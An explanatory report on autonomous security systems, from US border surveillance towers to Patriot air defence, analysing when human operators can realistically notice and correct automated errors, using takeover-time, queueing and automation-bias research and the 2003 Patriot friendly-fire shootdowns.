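# Autonomous security systems that operators cannot correct in time: limits of human intervention and the safety standards they call for

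## What autonomous security systems do and where a person can step in

An autonomous security system watches a place or a computer network for threats, sorts what it finds, and in some cases acts on the result without waiting for a person. Examples include surveillance towers on borders, cameras that look for guns in schools, anti-drone and air defences, and software that cuts an infected computer off from its network. Nearly all of them have an operator who monitors the system and can, at least in principle, approve, stop or change what it does. How much the operator can correct depends on what the system has already done or discarded by the time anything appears on a screen.

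### The towers on the US border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, runs several hundred surveillance towers. They are a useful first case because they automate much of the watching but little of the response.

An autonomous tower carries radar, cameras and a computer. The radar picks up movement, the camera turns towards it, and software compares the image with patterns learnt from earlier footage. CBP described the next steps in a privacy analysis, extracts of which were published in April 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit. The software determines, with no operator involved, whether the object is a human, an animal or a vehicle, and follows it across the field of view. It then sends operators an alert with the location and images, "for adjudication and response". People decide what happens next. According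 to Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023), Border Patrol staff look at the images and can send agents to the spot.

Some makers claim their systems draw finer distinctions. GDIT, the information-technology arm of General Dynamics, supplies about 200 of the towers. In Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, a GDIT vice-president says the training images for its new model covered cows, people, people with long rifles, and people with backpacks that might hold contraband. A camera can show a backpack but not its contents, so putting someone in that last class treats them as suspicious before any agent looks.

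The new GDIT tower also recognises images on the spot, which, according to Defense One, removes the need to send full-quality video to human monitors and lets the tower use a satellite link. This makes sense for a hilltop with no cable, but it may also leave the remote agent with less evidence. The agent can dismiss a false alert, such as a rancher mistaken for a smuggler, because the pictures behind it are sent too. But if the software mistakes a crouching person for a deer and sends nothing, and the full video never leaves the tower, nobody watching remotely can spot the mistake. An agent who can call up live video is better placed to notice, but needs a reason to ask for it.

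Counts of the towers differ. CBP had not disclosed a total, according to Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego*, and EFF, which had no inside access, had found at least 585 along the border with Mexico. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could ask the programme's officials. Its *DHS Annual Assessment* of June 2026 mostly gives the number along all US borders as 803, but gives it as 830 in one passage. Officials probably use the lower figure, since their goal of about 2,300 towers by March 2034 equals 803 plus 1,497 new ones.

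Not all of the 803 towers are autonomous, since the fleet includes older fixed towers and remote video towers, which CBP is refitting. CBP tried out the first five towers from the defence company Anduril in 2019, and Anduril announced its 300th autonomous tower in September 2024. CBP (2026) forecast an order for about 542 new towers and new sensors for about 348 old ones.

Much of the money comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* appropriates a combined $6.168 billion for eight purposes, including drug scanners at ports of entry and events "commemorating" border security, and sets no separate sum for towers. Officials told GAO that they expected about $1 billion from the act for towers. Government Technology reported that the law directed $6 billion to AI towers, and Defense One reported $2.7 billion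 for border surveillance technology, but neither figure matches the enacted text.

Congress barred CBP from spending the money on towers along the southwest or northern border unless CBP has tested them and accepted that they deliver autonomous capabilities. A tower qualifies if it uses algorithms to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time" and can then adjust its own operation "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control". This definition goes further than the one in the *Border Act of 2024, General Provisions Title*, an earlier bill that never became law. Under that bill, a system was autonomous if it identified things that staff would otherwise have to identify.

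The definition gives no error rate for "accurately", so the standard depends on CBP's test. In July 2025, only Anduril's towers met the requirement, according to The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025). By April 2026, four vendors had passed what CBP's commissioner called the "autonomy test", and he told lawmakers that outside validators and agents take part in it, as FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reported. Congress also left "operational adjustments" undefined, though turning a camera to follow a walker surely counts. The definition limits how much the machine may need people but does not specify what people must still be able to see or stop. A funding law of April 2026 also favors autonomy by barring CBP from spending certain procurement money on surveillance systems that are not autonomous, according to Biometric Update's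 *DHS funding law quietly advances biometric, surveillance infrastructure*.

Published evidence on how well the towers work is limited and mostly concerns the older ones. In October 2024, NBC News obtained an internal Border Patrol memo stating that about 30 per cent of the remote video towers were out of order, EFF wrote at the time. The House Homeland Security Committee (2024) cited unnamed sources who said that more than 66 per cent of the cameras in one upgrade programme were not working. Officials have since told GAO that availability has improved because of spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment. GAO lists three key performance parameters for the programme: detection, availability and data transmission. Judging by their names, none of them covers classification, the step that the new towers take over from agents.

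### From sensing to correction

The border sequence is one example of a sequence that all these systems follow. A sensor registers something, software classifies it, a person or machine decides on a response, and a person or machine carries it out. A person can correct an error at any point after sensing, as long as they have noticed it and can still reach whoever or whatever is acting on it.

Most border towers do nothing beyond issuing an alert. They cannot detain anyone, so any harm from a wrong alert comes through the people who respond to it. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, does not classify the towers as a "rights-impacting" use of AI because they only detect, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026). Civil-liberties groups object that the government could analyse the stored images later. An alert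 is also a reason to send armed agents to a particular person, and the label "human with rifle" will shape what they expect when they arrive. In 1997, long before the towers existed, a US Marine shot dead Esequiel Hernández Jr., an 18-year-old American whose memorial sign stands a few miles from a tower at Redford, Texas. No software was involved, but his death shows the harm that can occur when armed personnel respond, a stage the DHS policy leaves out.

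Other systems automate more of the process. The table shows typical arrangements, but products and settings vary. For example, a single air-defence battery may have both a manual and an automatic mode.

| System | What it does without approval | What people can undo | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tower | Detects, classifies and tracks; sends an alert | The alert; the dispatch of a patrol | A violent encounter; the death of someone nobody went to look for |
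| Weapon-detecting camera | Flags a suspected gun to a reviewer or to staff | The alert, until responders act on it | An injury in an armed police stop; an attack already under way |
| Face-recognition watch-list | Compares passing faces with a list; flags a match | The flag; a stop, by letting the person go | Time in custody; the escape of a wanted person |
| Anti-drone and air defence | In automatic modes, picks a target and jams or fires at it | The choice of target, before launch; jamming, by switching it off | A hit on the wrong aircraft; a strike by one it let through |
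| Automatic network defence | Blocks traffic, locks accounts, isolates computers | Nearly every block, once someone notices it | The outage in the meantime; the theft of data |

Engineers and lawyers describe the operator as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval for each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, no one can affect an individual action, although people chose the settings beforehand and may study the record afterwards. Network defences often handle routine threats this way because malicious software can spread faster than anyone can read a warning. The sharpest disputes are about weapons that select their own targets.

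The labels fit single actions better than whole machines. At a border tower, a human is in the loop for dispatching a patrol, because an agent has to send it. But the human is out of the loop when the software sends no alert, because nobody reviews the event. So the statement that "a human makes the final decision" can be true of every alert without covering the people and vehicles the software passed over.

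CBP wants its operators to monitor its surveillance systems less closely. At present, a single agent may sit before nearly a dozen monitors, Government Technology reported. In January 2024 the agency told contractors that too many crossings went undetected because agents spend long shifts at their computers, and that in future operators would need only to "periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance", according to documents described in The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol*. The complaint is fair, and a machine that does not tire may well catch more crossings. But an operator who checks only periodically can judge whether the system is behaving normally over a week, and will seldom be there when it makes a serious error.

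### Two kinds of harm

A security system can do harm by acting against the wrong person or object, or by failing to act against a real threat. The underlying errors are usually called false alarms, where the system reports a threat that is not there, and misses, where it fails to report one that is. The classifiers in these systems generally give each object a score and raise an alert when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more real intruders but also triggers more alerts for cattle, hikers and residents. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, while better sensors or better training can reduce both.

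On the border, a false alarm may send a patrol to someone walking on their own land. This becomes more likely as towers are placed closer to towns. In San Clemente, a Californian city of about 62,000 people, CBP proposed a tower a mile and a half inland, and the city asked for a ban on surveillance of neighbourhoods. According to EFF, CBP offered to configure the tower to avoid scanning neighbourhoods but refused to put this in the contract, because the system might need to follow smugglers from the sea through residential streets.

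A missed detection can harm migrants as well as the people a smuggler might go on to hurt. An analyst at the Migration Policy Institute told The Markup that remote towers and similar technology had helped the Border Patrol find migrants who were injured or short of water. If a tower is out of order, or its software fails to detect a person lying still under a bush, nobody goes to help. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that the government plans no wall along roughly 535 miles of the border and will rely on the terrain, ground sensors and towers, so detection depends most on the sensors along these stretches.

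The towers cause some harm even when they work as intended. Defense One cites a 2020 RAND study in which towers at certain sites hindered arrests because people went out of their way to avoid them. It also cites a 2025 study in *Political Geography* in which people who avoided the surveillance zones lost twice as much water on the alternative routes. Neither study covered the new AI towers, which might close off those routes or push people onto longer ones. Either way, an agent could not correct this harm by dismissing an alert, because false alerts don't cause it.

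### Four reasons why a correction fails

Any of four obstacles can keep an operator from stopping a wrong action. Whether a more attentive operator, or one with more authority, would help depends on which obstacle was present.

An operator may have too little time to correct an error. The intervention window runs from the first moment someone could notice the error to the last moment a correction could still prevent the harm. When a patrol has to drive across miles of desert, the window can be long, and an agent who looks again at the image can call the patrol back. When an air defence system faces a fast missile, the window may last seconds, and the operator spends some of that time working out what the display means.

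More time to intervene does not help an operator who does not notice the error. An agent with twenty minutes and a good radio may still accept a false "human" label because the blurred figure looks like a human. A miss is even harder to notice because there is no alert to question. Evidence of the error has to come from another source, such as a second sensor, a phone call from a rancher, or tyre tracks in the sand.

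A correction may not reach the people or machines acting on an alert, so they carry on. At Kenwood High School near Baltimore in 2025, police handcuffed a pupil over a supposed gun after reviewers had already cancelled the alert. Border agents face an ordinary version of this problem in their software, since an agent who knows that an alert is false can help only the colleagues who receive the correction. GAO found that CBP's plan for a single display combining its various sensors received no funding in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and that the programme was in effect on pause, although some towers were using other software to combine their data.

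Finally, the action may be irreversible. Such an action has a point of no return, after which nobody can stop or undo it, and this may not be the moment when the harm occurs. A crew may be unable to call back a missile after launch, even though it will not hit anything for several seconds. Cutting a hospital computer off from the network is easy to reverse, but it can still do lasting damage if a doctor needs the computer in that minute. If a border surveillance system misses a person without water, the point of no return comes when that person becomes too ill to save, which can be hours before anyone knows of the error.

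## The time a person needs and the time the system leaves

An operator who has spotted an error still has to stop it before it does harm. This works only if all the delays along the way add up to less than the intervention window:

*link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect < intervention window*

Link delay is the time it takes for the picture to reach the operator and for the command to get back to the machine. Noticing ends when the operator realises that something needs attention. Understanding means working out what the object is, where it is heading and what the system is about to do. Deciding includes any call to a superior for permission, and acting means pressing a button or saying a few words on the radio. The stop then has to take effect, which may require a launcher to stand down or a patrol to hear the message and pull over.

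The system's default determines what happens when the operator is late. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, a human is in the loop and must approve each action, so a late response lets a real threat through. At level six, the human is on the loop and has a limited time to veto, after which the system acts against the target it picked, even if that target is wrong.

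### How long people take

The communication link usually adds the smallest delay. In 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how long a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and the staff who advise it remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) lists average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and a longest worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo (2026), the largest robotaxi company, puts its median at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A half-second delay matters to someone steering by video, but much less to someone who needs several seconds to understand what the video shows.

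Most of the evidence on human delays comes from automated driving. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, until a warning or an obstacle calls for a response. Takeover time is measured from that moment until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants and is probably the largest analysis of its kind. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

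In studies that compared conditions directly, drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. In a few studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the warning used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. Drivers who were given more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A designer who lengthens the window by five seconds will therefore probably gain less than five seconds of margin.

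Almost all of these studies used simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, from which they calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. The average is most likely so short because these were test drivers who were watching the road. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency, in one drive while monitoring the car and in another while reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

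Takeover time does not measure whether the driver has understood the situation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Participants' grasp of the layout stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore have a poor idea of what is alongside.

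The danger can also keep growing after the driver acts. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 2,031 takeovers on ordinary roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time left before a collision at current speeds fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. Even when drivers braked or steered in time to avoid trouble, their response took a moment to work. In the events that involved braking, the average margin reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

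### What carries over to security work

The general pattern probably carries over to security systems better than the numbers do. People doing something else will respond more slowly than people who are watching, and a few will be much slower than average. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so a window that suits the average driver can be too short for many others. There is no obvious reason why operators of security systems should be different.

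But a driver has several advantages over a security operator. The driver can see the hazard through the windscreen and reach the brake pedal, and slowing down is rarely a serious mistake. An air-defence operator sees a symbol that software has already labelled, and holding fire may let a missile hit a city. The operator will therefore likely need longer to understand the situation and decide what to do.

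Remote operators also start with no knowledge of the situation. In interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described how a remote operator receives a notification, checks it, connects to the vehicle and only then assesses the situation. A border agent who opens a tower's live video after an alert is in much the same position.

A trained security crew expecting an attack may well react faster than a volunteer reading a newspaper in an experiment. But volunteers know that the experimenter will probably ask them to take over at some point, whereas an operator on a quiet night shift may stop paying attention.

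There are few public measurements of how quickly air-defence crews respond, but we do know how armies have dealt with having little time to respond. In both Gulf wars, according to Hawley and colleagues, American crews used the Patriot missile system against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It succeeded against the missiles, but it also engaged friendly forces because it misclassified what it was tracking. An automatic mode makes sense if people are too slow to approve each shot, but then it is also hard for them to veto a wrong one in time.

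### A 20-second veto

An air-defence system might announce a target and fire 20 seconds later unless the operator vetoes. In an ordinary case, the link might take half a second, the operator might need 3 seconds to notice the announcement, 9 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1.5 to act, and the launcher might need 1 second to stand down. The total is 18 seconds, which leaves two to spare.

If 18 seconds is the median, however, half of all vetoes take longer. If the operator's total time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, there is a long tail of slow responses like the one in the driving studies. With a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.5, about two-thirds of vetoes take between 11 and 30 seconds. The standard deviation of the total time is then roughly half the mean, and some of the takeover experiments that Liang and colleagues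 list vary just as much. In one of them, drivers on the phone took 2.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.29 seconds.

The veto has a 58 per cent chance of arriving in time, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below ln(20/18) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.21. So 42 out of every 100 vetoes come too late, even though the median time of 18 seconds is shorter than the 20-second window. The window would have to last 41 seconds for 95 per cent of vetoes to arrive in time, and 58 seconds for 99 per cent.

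Research on driving supports a similar margin. Liang and colleagues compared recommended time budgets with the takeover times in the same studies. Takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the budgets added an average buffer of 6 seconds, so the whole budget was a little over three times the takeover time. At the same ratio, a person who needs 18 seconds would have a window of about 59 seconds. I would not put much weight on the close agreement with the 99 per cent figure, since nobody has shown that the ratio holds for slower tasks, but a two-second margin is clearly far too small.

 

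These odds apply only to errors that the operator recognises. If operators recognised four errors in five, the system would still carry out more than half of its wrong decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that an overseer needs the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An army could truthfully say that a human can veto every shot this system fires, and the operator would still take the blame for shots they had no realistic chance of stopping.

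### One operator, many systems

So far the operator has had only one system to watch. Many have more, like the border agent with nearly a dozen monitors. Researchers who study people working with robots call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it like this:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If ten cameras together produce one alert a minute and each alert takes the operator 40 seconds, each camera needs 40 seconds of attention in every 600. That leaves 560 seconds of neglect time and gives a fan-out of 15, which is the number of such cameras one operator could handle. Ten cameras therefore look manageable, since they keep the operator busy only two-thirds of the time.

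An alert that arrives while the operator is busy has to wait. Queueing theory gives the mean wait as ρ ÷ (μ − λ), where λ is the arrival rate, μ is the rate at which the operator can handle alerts and ρ is λ ÷ μ. This assumes that alerts arrive at random, that handling times follow an exponential distribution and that the operator takes alerts in order. Here λ is 1 a minute, μ is 1.5 and ρ is two-thirds, so the mean wait is 80 seconds. The share of alerts that wait longer than a time *t* is ρe^(−(μ−λ)t), which is about 56 per cent for 20 seconds. If these systems acted 20 seconds after an alert, they would usually act before the operator had looked at it.

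Small increases in load make the wait much longer. With a quarter more alerts, the mean wait rises from 80 to 200 seconds. With 15 cameras, the number the fan-out formula allows, alerts arrive as fast as the operator can handle them and the queue grows without limit. Fan-out measures how much work a person can get through, and a system with a short intervention window needs far fewer cameras per operator than the formula allows.

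The assumption that alerts arrive at random may also be too optimistic. An attack can set off many sensors at once, and an attacker can send decoys to make sure it does. If all ten systems raise an alert at the same moment and each alert takes exactly 40 seconds, the last one waits six minutes. For comparison, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 participants up to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles.

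Robotaxi companies can use much higher ratios of vehicles to staff because their vehicles can usually wait for help, although they may block a street while they do. Operators defending a power station against an approaching drone do not have that time. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents answer requests for advice and do not drive the cars. If each request took a minute, the agents would be fully occupied when every vehicle asked for help once every 43 minutes. Outsiders cannot tell how close they are to that limit because none of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

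### What it costs to buy time

Adding operators shortens the queue the most. Under the same assumptions, a second operator cuts the mean wait from 80 seconds to 5, and only about 9 per cent of alerts wait more than 20 seconds. This costs money and may reduce patrols if the new operators come from the field, but it does not slow the system's response to real threats.

A second operator helps less with the 20-second veto, because neither person thinks any faster. If either operator can veto alone, and their times are independent, 83 per cent of vetoes arrive in time. In practice, two people looking at the same confusing picture will often both be slow. A second operator also increases the number of wrong vetoes. If each would wrongly veto 5 per cent of real threats, the pair would stop the system from firing at nearly 10 per cent. Requiring them to agree would prevent many of those wrong vetoes,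 but only 34 per cent of correct ones would then arrive in time.

A longer delay gives both the operator and the threat more time. The added risk depends on when it becomes too late to fire. In the table, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 80 seconds after the announcement. The last column shows the results if the operator can also confirm a real threat and fire at once, and does so as quickly as they would veto.

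| Delay before firing | Vetoes that arrive in time | Real threats missed if the system always waits | Real threats missed if the operator can fire early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 85% | 17% | 4% |
| 40 seconds | 94% | 33% | 6% |
| 60 seconds | 99% | 67% | 7% |

Whether a fixed delay is worth it depends on how many of the targets are wrong. Lengthening the delay from 20 to 30 seconds saves about 26 of every 100 wrong targets that the operator would veto, but misses 17 of every 100 real threats. During a missile barrage, when real threats might outnumber wrong targets by ten to one, the longer delay would miss about 170 threats for every 26 wrong targets it saved. Near a civilian airport in peacetime, where nearly everything in the air is harmless, the longer delay looks much better.

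The option to fire early greatly reduces the drawbacks of waiting, but the figures are based on the assumption that operators never confirm a wrong target and do not slow down when they have more time, although drivers do.

If the system announced its target ten seconds sooner without firing any later, 85 per cent of vetoes would arrive in time. But the software would have to classify the target from further away, usually with less evidence. It would then raise more false alarms or, with a stricter threshold, miss more threats. More false alarms would also lengthen the queue, so an operator with ten systems could end up with less time per alert than before. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms, and that they take over less well when given more time than they need.

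Slowing the machine works best when the machine itself is the hazard. A security robot that moves at half speed takes twice as long to reach someone it has misidentified, though a real intruder is more likely to get away. Slowing a network defence does not slow the attack. If the number of infected computers doubles every ten seconds, a 20-second pause quadruples it. The software could instead restrict a suspicious computer's connections at once and leave full isolation to the operator, but the remaining traffic may be enough for an attacker to copy files.

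The remaining option is to make the operator faster. Cutting the median time from 18 seconds to 12 would let 85 per cent of vetoes arrive in time without delaying any shots. Sound alerts, practice and free hands each save drivers a second or so, so operators would have to gain most of the six seconds by understanding the situation sooner, for example through a display that shows why the system chose its target. Pressing people to decide faster is riskier, since they may veto real threats or approve wrong targets. Prompt answers can be wrong even in routine work. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

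## Why people miss errors in alerts they are asked to check

An operator can only stop an error they notice, however long the intervention window is. Psychologists have studied three reasons people miss errors: attention drops during a long watch, people overlook things they seldom see, and they tend to accept a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. The first two mostly cause people to overlook real threats. Automation bias can lead them either to miss a real threat or to act on a false alarm, depending on which error the machine makes.

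### Long watches and rare threats

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, reduced the job to watching a pointer move round a blank dial in steps, one each second. Volunteers had to press a key when the pointer occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and about 26 per cent in the second. After that, the miss rate rose only slightly.

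McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared how 99 young adults performed at the start and end of a watch. By the end, participants wanted stronger evidence before reporting a signal, had more trouble telling signals from the background, and had more lapses of attention. A supervisor might correct the first problem by asking people to report more doubtful cases, but that won't help someone whose attention has lapsed.

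People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even during a short session. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Volunteers gave up each search sooner when they seldom found a tool.

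Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many such misses are slips of the hand, because people get used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated the test with harder, more luggage-like images, and volunteers still missed many rare targets. An undo button therefore probably helps with only some of these errors.

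The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a screening clinic over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a separate test, in which half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

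### A million scenes a day

Suppose a network of gun-detecting cameras analyses a million scenes a day, and one scene in ten million contains a real weapon. A weapon then appears once every ten days on average. If the software detects 95 per cent of weapons and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless scenes, it produces 0.095 correct alerts and about 10 false ones a day. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is

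*0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 10) = 0.94 per cent*

Even if the software correctly cleared 99.999 per cent of harmless scenes, reviewers would see about 105 false alerts for every real one. If five reviewers shared the work, each would see a real weapon about once every 53 days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and the habit might do no harm for weeks.

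Weapons are about as rare among these alerts as tools were in the hardest version of the luggage experiment. If reviewers also missed 30 per cent of the weapons the cameras flagged, the cameras and reviewers together would catch 66.5 per cent of weapons instead of 95 per cent. This estimate may be too low, since the software marks the suspicious object for reviewers, while the volunteers had to search a whole picture. But the volunteers also had an advantage, because they knew that a tool would turn up before the session ended.

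Reducing false alarms helps, but only a very large reduction changes what a reviewer expects. Cutting them tenfold would raise the positive predictive value to about 9 per cent, and cutting them a hundredfold would raise it to about 49 per cent. If the maker did this by raising the alert threshold, the software would also miss more weapons. Even at 95 per cent detection, it misses about one weapon every 200 days.

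### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Reviewers learn to doubt a machine that gives mostly false alerts, but they also learn to stop checking one that is nearly always right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges. Some had a computer that reported important events and recommended responses, usually correctly. When it failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no computer. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it around two-thirds of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

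Experience partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the right category for 82 per cent of the images when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

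People who check text from a chatbot make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its advice. All the doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT and were free to ignore it, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others.

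*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), which covers 74 studies, mostly from health care, suggests a smaller effect overall. It estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. A good aid can still improve results on average, because it gives correct advice far more often than wrong advice. But its users then become less likely to catch the remaining errors, which is a serious problem if they are meant to be the safeguard.

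### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

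Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and the Army originally advised against using its automatic mode. Crews first used that mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, its apparent success led the Army to trust it too much, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado returning from Iraq, shot down at 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003. It had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator.

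The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the symbol was wrong. The Patriot software used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew also had identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground unit sends a signal and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The most likely reason was that the aircraft's IFF equipment had lost power, a failure the cockpit may not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

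The software had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, but to the crew it probably looked like confirmation that the target was hostile. If they treated it as a separate check on the symbol, they were counting the same evidence twice.

The crew lacked other evidence that could have corrected them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

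The crew had about one minute to decide. Under the assumptions used for the 20-second veto, operators who recognised the error would complete 99 per cent of their vetoes within a minute. The Ministry of Defence says that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

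#### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of the launch differ. According to Hawley, interference between radars created a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. If this is right, the director either did not know or had forgotten that the order would remove the last barrier to firing.

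The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on a summary from US Central Command, describes a deliberate launch. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake. Each report made the other operators more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

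The summary does not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a missile, and Hawley does not mention the mutual confirmation. Both accounts could be partly true, since interference might have misled two batteries at once. In either case, the second check missed the error. Agreement between operators is weak evidence that an alert is correct if they all rely on similar radars and the same classification software.

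#### What the 18 per cent figure measures

Critics of Patriot often cite a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent, which is the share of its engagements that were against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, so the figure is weak evidence of what the rate would be in another war.

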